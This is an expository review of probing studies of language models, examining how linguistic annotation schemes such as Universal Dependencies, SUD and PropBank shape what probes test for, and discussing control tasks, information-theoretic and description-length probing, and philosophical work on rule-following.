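# Linguistic annotation schemes as assumed targets in probing studies of language models

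## What do probing studies borrow from linguistics?

A probing study is an experiment on the internal activity of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The experimenter records the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence. The experimenter then trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the sentence from those numbers, such as which words are nouns or which noun is the subject of which verb. If the probe does well on new sentences, the numbers contain information about that property. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, adopted the method in the second half of the 2010s and have since published several hundred such studies.

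The properties that probes test for come from linguistics. A probe learns from examples that people have labeled by following an annotation scheme, a set of labels and rules for marking up text. Each scheme applies a linguistic formalism, a theory-based way of describing structure. Linguists have proposed many formalisms and still argue over them, sometimes about points as basic as which word in a phrase governs the others. A high probe score therefore shows that a model's activity matches one particular description of language, but does not necessarily show that the model divides language the same way. Judging whether it does requires knowing how much of the description reflects facts about language and how much reflects decisions its designers could have made differently.

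### Representations and probes

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every word's vector using the words around it, so "ring" gets one vector in a sentence about jewellery and a different one in a sentence about telephones. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the model that probing researchers have used most. Its large version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. No single number has an obvious meaning to a human reader, so researchers need a probe to interpret the vectors.

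*Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), a review of work on syntax in language models, describes probing with two formulas. The model M turns an input word x into a vector representation, h = M(x). The probe for a property A is a function that maps this vector to one label from a finite set, y = f_A(h). If the word is "keys" and the property is part of speech, the probe should return "noun". Training adjusts the probe but not the language model. If the probe then labels most words correctly in sentences held back from training, researchers call the property decodable from the representation, whether or not the model uses it.

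Probing studies take their labels from linguistics partly because general benchmarks have weaknesses, which Li (2022) describes in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*. On two well-known benchmarks, models passed the human score within months of release. Models can do this by exploiting accidents in the data, for instance by guessing that two sentences contradict each other whenever one contains a negation. Linguists have spent decades working out which sentences are grammatical and how form relates to meaning, and test material built on that work lets an experimenter rule out many shortcuts. Linguistic labels were also practical to use because treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, were already plentiful. An earlier generation of NLP researchers had needed them to train parsers.

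### One sentence under four schemes

The table shows how four widely used schemes would mark the sentence "Mary has pushed John at school". In the two columns for trees, every word depends on another word, called its head, except for one word, the root.

| Word | Penn Treebank tag | UD tag | Head in UD | Head in SUD | PropBank role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | NNP (proper noun, singular) | PROPN | pushed | has | Arg0 |
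| has | VBZ (verb, third person singular present) | AUX | pushed | root | none |
| pushed | VBN (verb, past participle) | VERB | root | has | the predicate |
| John | NNP | PROPN | pushed | pushed | Arg1 |
| at | IN (preposition or subordinating conjunction) | ADP | school | pushed | location, with "school" |
| school | NN (noun, singular) | NOUN | pushed | at | location, with "at" |

The Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of American English, has 45 part-of-speech tags, while Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme meant to serve many languages, has 17. Despite the longer list, some Penn tags cover words that UD puts in separate classes. Penn gives "has" the same tag as "pushes" because both are third-person present-tense verbs, while UD separates auxiliaries from main verbs. The Penn tag for "at" also covers "although", which UD puts in a different class. Two researchers who train probes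 on these different tag sets are therefore looking for different groupings of words, though both would report a result on "part of speech".

The trees diverge further. UD links content words directly and attaches function words to them, so "pushed" is the root, "has" depends on it, and "at" depends on "school". One advantage of this appears when languages express the same meaning in different ways. Kulmizev and Nivre compare an English sentence about a dog that chased a cat "from the room" with its Finnish equivalent, where the ending of a single word, *huoneesta*, expresses "from". UD attaches the word for "room" to the verb in both languages. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of UD, keeps the older practice of making function words the heads. In its tree, "has" is the root, "pushed" depends on "has", and "school" depends on "at". Of the six words, only "John" has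 the same head in both trees. SUD has the advantage of linking "has" directly to the subject it agrees with, which would require "have" if it were plural. In UD, the two words are two steps apart.

PropBank describes events instead of grammatical links. Its annotators label each participant with a semantic role, the part it plays in the event. If Mary pushes John at school, Mary is Arg0, John is Arg1, and "at school" gets a general label for location. PropBank numbers the roles to avoid committing to a universal list of roles such as agent, instrument and beneficiary, which linguists have never agreed on. Arg0 is typically the participant most like an agent and Arg1 the one most like a patient, while the higher numbers mean different things for different verbs. This numbering leaves it somewhat unclear what participants with the same label have in common.

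### From annotation to score

In *What do you learn from context?*, one of the best-known studies of this kind, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) took most of their labels from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus whose role labels follow PropBank, and their dependency labels from an English UD treebank. In one of their example sentences, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the annotators had tagged "brand" as a noun. The researchers ran the sentence through a fixed language model, collected one vector per word, and gave the probe the vector for "brand" together with the correct tag.

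Many properties belong to a pair of word groups rather than a single word, so Tenney and colleagues devised a common format called edge probing. Each item has a first span of words, an optional second span and a set of labels. For "Mary pushed John", the first span is the verb, the second is "Mary", and the label is Arg0. The probe combines the vectors in each span into one, using a weighted average with learned weights. It then joins the two results and passes them through a small two-layer network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each possible label. Training moves the numbers for the correct labels towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The probe has no access to words outside the two spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from the language model's vectors. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share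 of right labels that the probe found.

With BERT-large and a learned mixture of its layers, the probe scored 96.9 on part of speech, 95.4 on dependency relations and 92.3 on semantic roles. These scores are hard to interpret without baselines, and Tenney and colleagues provided several. A probe on BERT's context-free word vectors, which are the same wherever the word occurs, scored 88.1, 80.2 and 76.5 on the three tasks. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can often predict part of speech from the word alone. For ELMo, a slightly older model, they also tested a copy with random weights above the word level. It beat the context-free vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over those vectors. Giving the context-free probe a window of two words on either side closed 79% of the gap to full ELMo.

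In this design, the annotation determines which words the probe receives as well as the correct answers. In the dependency task, the probe receives a word and its head, as the treebank defines them, and only has to name the relation between them. For "Mary has pushed John at school", a UD treebank would pair "Mary" with "pushed", while an SUD treebank would pair it with "has". Since the probe never has to find the head, a high score cannot show that the model ties "Mary" more closely to one verb than to the other. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, which they adopted to isolate one phenomenon at a time and keep scores comparable across tasks.

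The test suite used by Tenney and colleagues includes two competing schemes for labeling who did what to whom. PropBank assigns each participant a single role, while semantic proto-roles have annotators mark a list of attributes, such as whether the participant was aware of taking part or changed state. For ELMo, context added 19.0 points over the word-only baseline on PropBank's core roles, but only 4.7 and 1.0 points on the two proto-role datasets. Because core roles closely follow grammatical position, Tenney and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models encode syntax better than meaning. A study that used only PropBank labels would have made the model's context vectors seem to add much more information about events and their participants.

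### A tree as a set of distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019) ran a harder test in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They asked whether a probe could recover the whole tree without receiving any part of it. A tree defines the distance between any two of its words as the number of links on the path between them. The full set of distances is enough to redraw the tree, because words at distance 1 are neighbours. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a way of measuring distance between word vectors that would reproduce the distances in the tree.

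The structural probe consists of a single matrix B, which transforms every word vector in the same way. The squared distance between words i and j after the transformation is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

In words: subtract one vector from the other, apply B to the difference, square each number in the result and add up the squares. Training searches for the matrix that brings these values as near as possible to the tree distances d_T across all sentences in the training set:

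$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \big|$$

Here ℓ runs over the sentences, and dividing by the squared sentence length |s_ℓ|² keeps long sentences from dominating, since they contain many more word pairs. Hewitt and Manning wanted a probe too simple to learn parsing by itself, so the matrix can only stretch some directions of the space and flatten others.

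To test their probe on a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning (2019) connected its words by the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance and calculated the percentage of treebank links that this set recovered. This measure is an undirected variant of the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words assigned the same head as in the treebank. The best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5. Joining each word to the next scored 48.9, and an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free vectors scored 59.8. A similar probe predicted each word's depth in the tree, which gives the direction of the links, and identified the root in about 90% of sentences. A matrix that reduced the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as a full-sized one, so the syntactic information occupies a small part of the vector space.

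These trees followed Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD, and the paper states the assumption behind that choice: "capturing most aspects of the formalism implies an understanding of English syntactic structure". An accompanying article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, describes the idea as a latent parse tree that every sentence has but the network cannot access. Its running example is "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, although "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence. The example illustrates well why linguists want trees, but the count of four depends on a convention. The path runs from "was" through "chef", "ran" and "to" to "store". UD instead places "to" beneath "store", which shortens the path to three links.

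In a footnote, Hewitt and Manning call decisions about the heads of prepositional phrases and about auxiliaries "somewhat arbitrary". They argue that using distances helps to avoid these decisions, because a representation can depart from the treebank on such points and still encode roughly the same overall structure. The sentence about Mary and John allows a rough check. If direction is ignored, the UD and SUD trees share three of their five links ("has" with "pushed", "pushed" with "John", "at" with "school"), whereas only one head in six matches. But the two trees give different distances for ten of the fifteen pairs of words. "Mary" and "school", for example, are two links apart in UD and four in SUD. Ignoring direction therefore reduces the effect of the choice of scheme, but the distances on which the probe trains still depend on it.

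### How settled are the labels?

Part-of-speech tags seem to be the safest labels that probing studies borrow, but some are inconsistent or lack a clear linguistic basis. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes*, a benchmark of more than 200 probing datasets, treat the labels of such datasets as typically unambiguous, and few people would dispute the tag for a word like "school". By 2011, automatic taggers for English matched the hand-assigned tags on about 97.3% of words, but only 56% of sentences were free of error. Better learning algorithms had little more to offer. Many of the remaining errors came from the hand-assigned tags, which annotators had applied inconsistently or for which their guidelines gave no firm answer. Better descriptive linguistics promised larger gains, but only up to a point, since some words do not fit neatly into any one of a few dozen classes. "Near" takes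 an object as a preposition does ("near the station") and has a comparative as an adjective does ("nearer"). Annotators can agree to tag it one way, which makes the data consistent but does not give the tag a linguistic basis. When a probe matches about 97% of tags, a mismatch may therefore come from the label as easily as from the model.

Linguists who compare languages have a more basic objection. Haspelmath (2007), in *Pre-established categories don't exist*, argues that there is no universal list from which a linguist, or a child, could pick the categories of a language. Linguists identify a category such as "adjective" or "subject" by formal tests, but the tests differ from language to language, so no set of necessary and sufficient criteria applies to all of them. Evidence from newly described languages is also not converging on a short list of categories. For example, Japanese has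 two classes of adjective-like words, one closer to verbs and the other closer to nouns, and Godoberi, a language of the Caucasus, has a case for the experiencer of a handful of verbs. Haspelmath concludes that disputes over whether Mandarin property words are adjectives or verbs, or whether a certain phrase in Tagalog is a subject or a topic, have no answer because they presuppose a universal list.

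This does not make grammar arbitrary. Haspelmath grants that every language needs categories, because speakers could not use it productively without them, and that similarities across languages are hardly accidental. The English and Japanese passives share many properties, but they are not the same thing. Linguists who share Haspelmath's view often compare languages using "comparative concepts", yardsticks they define for the purpose and keep separate from the categories of any one language. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, disputes that separation.

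The argument matters most for multilingual probing. If a probe recovers the UD tag for adjectives in both English and Mandarin, it has recovered a grouping that UD's designers applied to both languages so that they could be compared. The result leaves open whether either language, or the model, has such a category. The problem is much smaller for a study of English nouns, since "English noun" can be a good category of English. Haspelmath also remarks that rival analyses of one language are often notational variants, which capture the same generalizations in different terms. These variants still matter for probing because a probe is trained on the notation. Two trees can express the same facts about "Mary has pushed John at school" and still give the structural probe different distances to reproduce.

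Kulmizev and Nivre make the corresponding point about trees, arguing that syntactic representations are not linguistic data. Only a sentence's coding properties (word order, function words and endings) are observable. The structure behind them is an abstraction that linguists infer, and it differs between theories. Converting trees from one framework to another usually relies on rules of thumb and loses information. A result obtained with a given treebank therefore depends on the assumption that the treebank's analysis is correct, and a high attachment score does not show whether another plausible analysis would have scored as well. They do not recommend giving up treebanks, because some questions cannot be studied without them, but they would prefer methods that presuppose no particular analysis where such methods exist.

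Defenders of the schemes have a substantial reply, much of which appears in *Schrödinger's Tree*. Hardly anyone now disputes that sentences have hierarchical structure as well as word order. "Old men and women" can mean that only the men are old or that the women are too, and the simplest explanation is that the same words can group in two ways. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". Groups of words also behave as units. "There" can replace "at school", and the answer "She has" to a question about Mary and John leaves out exactly the words "pushed John at school". Annotation schemes encode regularities of this kind, so a probe that recovers the labels has recovered well-supported structure.

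The reply is stronger for some labels than for others. Both trees of the example treat "at school" as a unit. In SUD, "pushed John at school" also forms its own branch. In UD, every other word in the sentence depends directly or indirectly on "pushed", including "Mary" and "has", so no branch contains only those four words, though one could work out the group from the labels on the links. The tests for units support the group's existence, but linguists who accept the tests can still disagree about which word should head it. The evidence is strong that English has nouns, verbs, phrases and subjects, but much weaker for the exact boundaries of the word classes, the choice of heads and the number of roles. An overall accuracy figure combines all of these.

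### Which properties, languages and models

How much the unsettled part matters depends on what researchers have probed for. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all later language models. The articles include probing studies, behavioural tests and studies of internal mechanisms. Most deal with formal syntax: dependency and constituent structure, agreement, parts of speech, hierarchical structure and word order. Phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as negation, ellipsis and the reference of pronouns, have received much less attention. The review attributes this imbalance to convenience, because the popular phenomena are relatively easy to study with existing NLP tools, above all in English.

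Waldis and colleagues found a similar concentration in a separate survey of 274 probing studies, covering 289 tasks and 161 models. Part of speech was the most frequently probed property. BERT was the test model for 72% of the tasks, and larger recent models were almost absent. In the sample of Graichen and colleagues, BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. The two surveys also disagree about what counts as syntax, since Waldis and colleagues classify negation under reasoning and Graichen and colleagues treat it as a syntactic phenomenon.

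Graichen and colleagues checked the outcomes of 147 studies with a probing component and found that 85% reported recovering the syntactic information they targeted. Publication bias towards positive results may explain some of this success. The success rate also hardly varies between phenomena, whereas tests of the models' behaviour show that some phenomena are clearly harder than others. They take this mismatch as a sign that successful probing does not reliably measure the quality of the underlying representations. The number of studies that probed BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing.

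The articles are most lopsided in their choice of languages. English is the only language in 69% of them and is included in 91%. According to Haspelmath, linguists modelled most of the categories now in general use on the grammatical traditions of Latin and English. Researchers have therefore done most of their probing where the borrowed labels fit best, and very little in the languages whose grammars prompted the objection.

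## What does a high probe score show about a model's own categories?

A supervised probe can output only the labels it was trained on, so a probe trained on the 17 UD tags assigns each word one of those tags, however the language model itself groups words. A score of 97% shows that the model's representation contains enough information to tell the tags apart. The probe could score that high even if the model had sixty finer groups that fit inside the tags, or groups that cut across the tags but still allowed the probe to reconstruct the tags.

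Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), themselves probing researchers, object in *Asking without Telling* that methods such as probing "only track predictability of pre-defined categories". Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) include this restriction in their definition of a probe in *Probing artificial neural networks*, where the target features are "defined independently from the system".

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a widely used critical survey, lists the need to define properties in advance as a shortcoming of probing. Researchers are limited to existing annotations, which often cover only English and only certain properties. They also have to choose properties they already believe are relevant to the model's task, which can bias their conclusions. Belinkov knew of only one attempt to avoid this, an experiment in which Michael and colleagues withheld the detailed labels. Belinkov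 concluded that probes are mainly useful to researchers who already expect certain properties to matter.

### Seven ways to divide four groups

A small invented example shows how little a perfect score can mean. Suppose a model sorts words into four groups and gives every word in a group the same vector:

- singular nouns such as "dog": (1, 0, 0, 0)
- plural nouns such as "dogs": (0, 1, 0, 0)
- singular verbs such as "barks": (0, 0, 1, 0)
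- plural verbs such as "bark": (0, 0, 0, 1)

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on. With the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and a threshold of zero, the total is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, so the probe separates nouns from verbs perfectly. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) separate singular from plural equally well, and (−1, 1, 1, −1) separate words that end in -s from words that do not. A probe can also separate any one group from the other three, with a weight of 1 for that group and −1 for the rest. A linear probe can therefore get a perfect score on all seven ways of splitting the four groups in two.

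A researcher who had only noun and verb labels would train one of these seven probes, score 100% and report that the model distinguishes nouns from verbs. That would be true, but so would the six reports based on the other probes. Any two of the four vectors are √2 apart, so "dog" is as far from "dogs" as it is from "barks". The probe puts singular and plural nouns in a single class only because the labels do, since nothing in the representation groups them.

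With k groups arranged in this way, there are 2^(k−1) − 1 two-way divisions, and a linear probe could read each of them perfectly. For 45 groups, one for each Penn Treebank tag, that would be about 17.6 trillion divisions. BERT-large's vectors easily have enough dimensions for such an arrangement. Real word vectors are much less tidy, but a linear probe can still find a great many divisions in a space with many dimensions.

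### Control tasks

A high score can also mislead because the probe may simply have memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a control task. They drew one of the 45 Penn tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a plural noun. Since these labels have no linguistic basis, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo above the context-free word vectors.

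| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network does nearly as well on nonsense tags. Its accuracy advantage of a tenth of a point over the linear probe is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to recover there, rather than because that layer represents part of speech better.

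Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the standard check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to states recorded during a model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe on these states could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning each state occurred, so one set of control labels depends on position instead of word. A control task guards against a shortcut the researcher has anticipated.

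*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone. The paper's method, which prompts the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. Selectivity would have ranked this method below the other probes tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

Even a flawless control task would not answer the objection about categories, because it compares a linguistic scheme with random labels rather than with another sensible scheme. In the four-group example, words in the same group share a vector, so a probe cannot memorize them one by one. If the groups are large and of equal size, the probes for noun–verb, number and final -s each score 100% on their real labels and about 50% on random ones.

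### Why information cannot rank schemes

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much information a representation contains about each scheme. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that this cannot work. They used mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and a representation R,

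$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.

BERT computes its vectors R from the sentence S alone, so R cannot contain more information about the labels T than S does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. Under that assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so R cannot contain less information about the labels than S does either, and I(T;R) = I(T;S). The assumption is mild if one ignores rounding in computers, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, and even vectors drawn at random would almost never coincide.

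The proof puts no condition on the labels. If a sentence and the UD guidelines together determine every UD label, the representation contains everything needed to predict those labels. The same holds for SUD, for the Penn tags and for a scheme that sorts words by their third letter. The number of bits may differ, because a scheme with more labels usually has more uncertainty to remove, but the representation always removes all of it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the representation.

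Pimentel and colleagues showed experimentally how far actual probes are from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with context-free word vectors in eleven languages, and estimated that BERT's vectors contained more information about part of speech in only five languages and less in the other six. For Turkish, the estimated gain was −4.2%. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Some estimates were negative because a probe with limited training data cannot extract all the information in the vectors. In practice, then, probe scores reflect how easily a probe can learn the labels from the vectors, and Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

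Researchers usually favour easy extraction by allowing only linear probes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because with enough random features a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities as well from an untrained network of about 100 units as from a trained network. Their other tests used vision models, so it is unclear how closely language models follow this pattern.

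### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a measure of ease. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the word vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the vectors have a clear structure with respect to the labels, she can save bits by sending a probe that predicts most of the labels, along with whatever Bob needs to correct its errors. The total length of the message is

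$$L = L_{\text{probe}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where p(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y_i for the vector x_i. A correct label with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.015. A large, intricate probe may predict the labels well, but the message must then include the probe too.

Voita and Titov calculated the message length in two ways. Their variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that need not be exact. In their online code, Alice sends the labels in batches and never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at about 5.5 bits each for 45 tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until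 all the labels have arrived. The message is short if a probe learns the labels from few examples.

On ELMo's context-free layer, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). This makes some sense because each word has only one random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. Judged by accuracy, the layer would seem to represent random tags better than part of speech. Description length gives the opposite and more sensible ranking, with shorter codes for the real tags. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code took 173 and 302. The variational method also prunes units that the probe does not need, and it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy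 favoured the random tags in eight of them, while description length favoured the real tags in all ten.

Description length improves on mutual information for the question of categories because it can distinguish two schemes that the sentence determines equally well. If UD labels took half as many bits to transmit as another set with the same number and frequency of labels, the representation would have a more regular structure with respect to UD. When the number or frequency of labels differs, the comparison is harder to interpret, since a coarse scheme with three labels leaves less to transmit than a fine one with forty-five. The result also depends on the chosen family of probes.

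Description length ranks only the schemes that someone has thought to test. The shortest code among four annotation schemes may still be far longer than the code for a grouping that no linguist has proposed. Schemes can also tie. In the four-group example, dividing the words into nouns and verbs, by number, or by final -s gives the same code length if the groups are equal in size and the method treats every dimension alike.

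### What a failed probe can rule out

Probing is not circular, because training a probe on a set of labels does not guarantee that it will succeed. Ivanova and colleagues describe the mathematical form of a probe as a hypothesis about how a representation is organized, and success is more interesting when that form is simple. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a good example, because most sets of vectors would not reproduce tree distances under a single linear map. The probe recovered far fewer links from an untrained network than from BERT. The experiment used the treebank only as a yardstick, much as some linguists use comparative concepts, and did not need to assume that BERT contains Stanford Dependencies.

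Untrained networks sometimes score almost as well as trained ones, so critics suspect that probes succeed on anything. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of this to the test data. They examined 17 datasets and found many test items that a probe could answer by memorization, because the same words appeared in the training data with only one label. Such items made up 97% of the Penn Treebank part-of-speech test and 32% of a semantic role test. After they were removed, untrained networks lost more accuracy than trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. For semantic roles, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 7.5% with BERT and by 12.8% with an untrained copy. Simple probes can therefore distinguish a model that has learned about language from one that has not, if the test is hard enough. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also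 argue that description-length probes are not inherently better at making this distinction.

When a probe outperforms baselines for an untrained network, memorization and random labels, the model's representation contains learned structure that at least partly matches the annotation scheme. Probing therefore doesn't assume its own conclusion. But none of these baselines is a competing linguistic analysis, so the result doesn't rule out other schemes that would have passed the same test.

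A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because a probe can miss structure that the model represents in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear version of the structural probe that recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so the linear probes had missed some of the structure. Early probing papers often took a low score as a sign that the model did not represent a property.

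### Decodable, salient or used

A high probe score directly supports only the claim that a probe can decode the label from the model's vectors. It does not directly show that the distinction stands out in the arrangement of the vectors even without the labels, or that the model uses the distinction when it predicts words. Much of the disagreement over probing comes from treating these three claims as one.

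The four groups can show how a decodable division differs from a salient one. Suppose a second model represents each word with only two numbers and places the groups at the corners of a rectangle, with "dog" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (0, 1), "barks" at (3, 0) and "bark" at (3, 1). The first number separates nouns from verbs, and the second separates singular from plural. The table compares the two models, assuming groups of equal size. "Variance explained" is the share of the total variation among the vectors that the division accounts for.

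| Division | First model: best linear score | First model: variance explained | Second model: best linear score | Second model: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 100% | 33% | 100% | 90% |
| Singular or plural | 100% | 33% | 100% | 10% |
| Final -s or not | 100% | 33% | 75% | 0% |

A probe for nouns and verbs scores 100% on both models, but that division stands out from the others only in the second. A probe is a genuine test because it can fail, as the one for final -s now does on the second model, where no straight line separates "dogs" and "barks" from "dog" and "bark".

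To measure variance explained, researchers run the probe backwards, predicting the vectors from the labels. Ivanova and colleagues recommend this when comparing two sets of features, because both sets may be equally decodable while one accounts for more of the activity. When Kutluozen and colleagues tested their simulated networks, an ordinary linear probe scored almost perfectly on both a trained and an untrained network. With the probe reversed, the two hidden quantities explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the untrained one. A low figure is not conclusive, because a network can encode a property faithfully along a curved surface that a linear measure misses.

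Another test of salience is whether a probe generalizes to cases outside its training data. In the second model, a probe trained to separate "dog" from "barks" also separates "dogs" from "bark", because the direction from noun to verb is the same for singular and plural words. In the first model, the two directions are at right angles, and the singular probe gives "dogs" and "bark" the same score. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures how closely the two directions align by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the second model and 0 for the first, and shows that this cosine predicts how well a linear probe generalizes.

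Neuroscientists have found this gap between decodable and salient divisions in monkeys' brains. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded neurons in two monkeys trained on visual cues that meant either "choose the same target as last time" or "switch". The task's eight conditions can be divided evenly in two in 35 ways, and in one monkey a linear decoder could recover almost all of these divisions while the cue was on the screen. Far fewer could be decoded in conditions the decoder had not been trained on. In that monkey, the decoder generalized to new conditions for the shape of the cue but not for the rule, although the rule was decodable; in the other monkey, the reverse was true. Both monkeys performed the task equally accurately, but their reaction times differed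 in ways that matched the recordings. Testing only whether the rule could be decoded would have missed the difference between the two monkeys' recordings.

A salient division may still play no part in what a model does. If the later layers of the second model used only the second number in each vector, the wide gap between nouns and verbs would have no effect on the output, while the narrow gap between singular and plural would determine it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical proposal with separate criteria for whether a representation carries information and whether the model uses it. To test for use, researchers have to change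 the representation and see whether the output changes. In the early interventions that Belinkov reviews, some decodable properties affected predictions and others made little difference.

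## What would it take for a model to have a grammatical category?

Suppose a probe can find the subject of an English sentence in a model's vectors 95% of the time, far above every baseline. Given "The man with the children waves at us", it picks "man". This score shows that the subject is decodable, but leaves open whether the model has a category of subjects. Philosophers asked a similar question about human speakers long before anyone probed a language model. English speakers say "the man waves" and "the children wave" without thinking, though few of them could state the rule. Linguists can state it in several ways, and the philosophers' question was what would make one of those statements true of the speakers as well as of their speech.

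### Fitting a rule and following it

In a short 1970 paper on the methods of linguistics, the American philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it, and Quine's clear cases were people who know the rule and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed an intermediate case, in which rules that speakers cannot state still guide their speech. Quine objected that two different grammars can generate exactly the same sentences, so what people say fits both equally well and cannot show which one guides them. He allowed that the question might be answerable, but he wanted the answer tied to something observable besides speakers' judgments of which sentences are well formed.

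The difficulty also applies to neural networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour may fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could distinguish between the two rules. Even then, the remaining rule would only describe what the network does, without explaining what causes it.

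### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, replied to Quine in 1981 with an invented language. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald. One can write down the meanings in two ways:

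- The list theory has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. One of them states that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- The word theory has an axiom for each of the twenty words, such as "a refers to John" and "F applies to bald things". One more axiom makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to.

Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories. A speaker with a hundred separate abilities, one per sentence, would therefore talk exactly like a speaker with one ability per word. Evans pointed out that the two would still differ in how they learn. A speaker with one ability per word who has learned "a" and "F" from other sentences will understand "Fa" on first hearing, while a speaker with one ability per sentence will have to learn "Fa" separately.

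The speakers would also differ in which sentences they lose after damage. If an injury destroys a speaker's grasp of the word "a", the speaker loses all ten sentences that contain it. A speaker with a hundred separate abilities could also lose ten sentences, but nothing would make those ten share a word. If the ten were lost at random, the chance that they would all share a name or a predicate would be about one in 866 billion. Such observations meet Quine's demand because they go beyond which sentences the speaker accepts.

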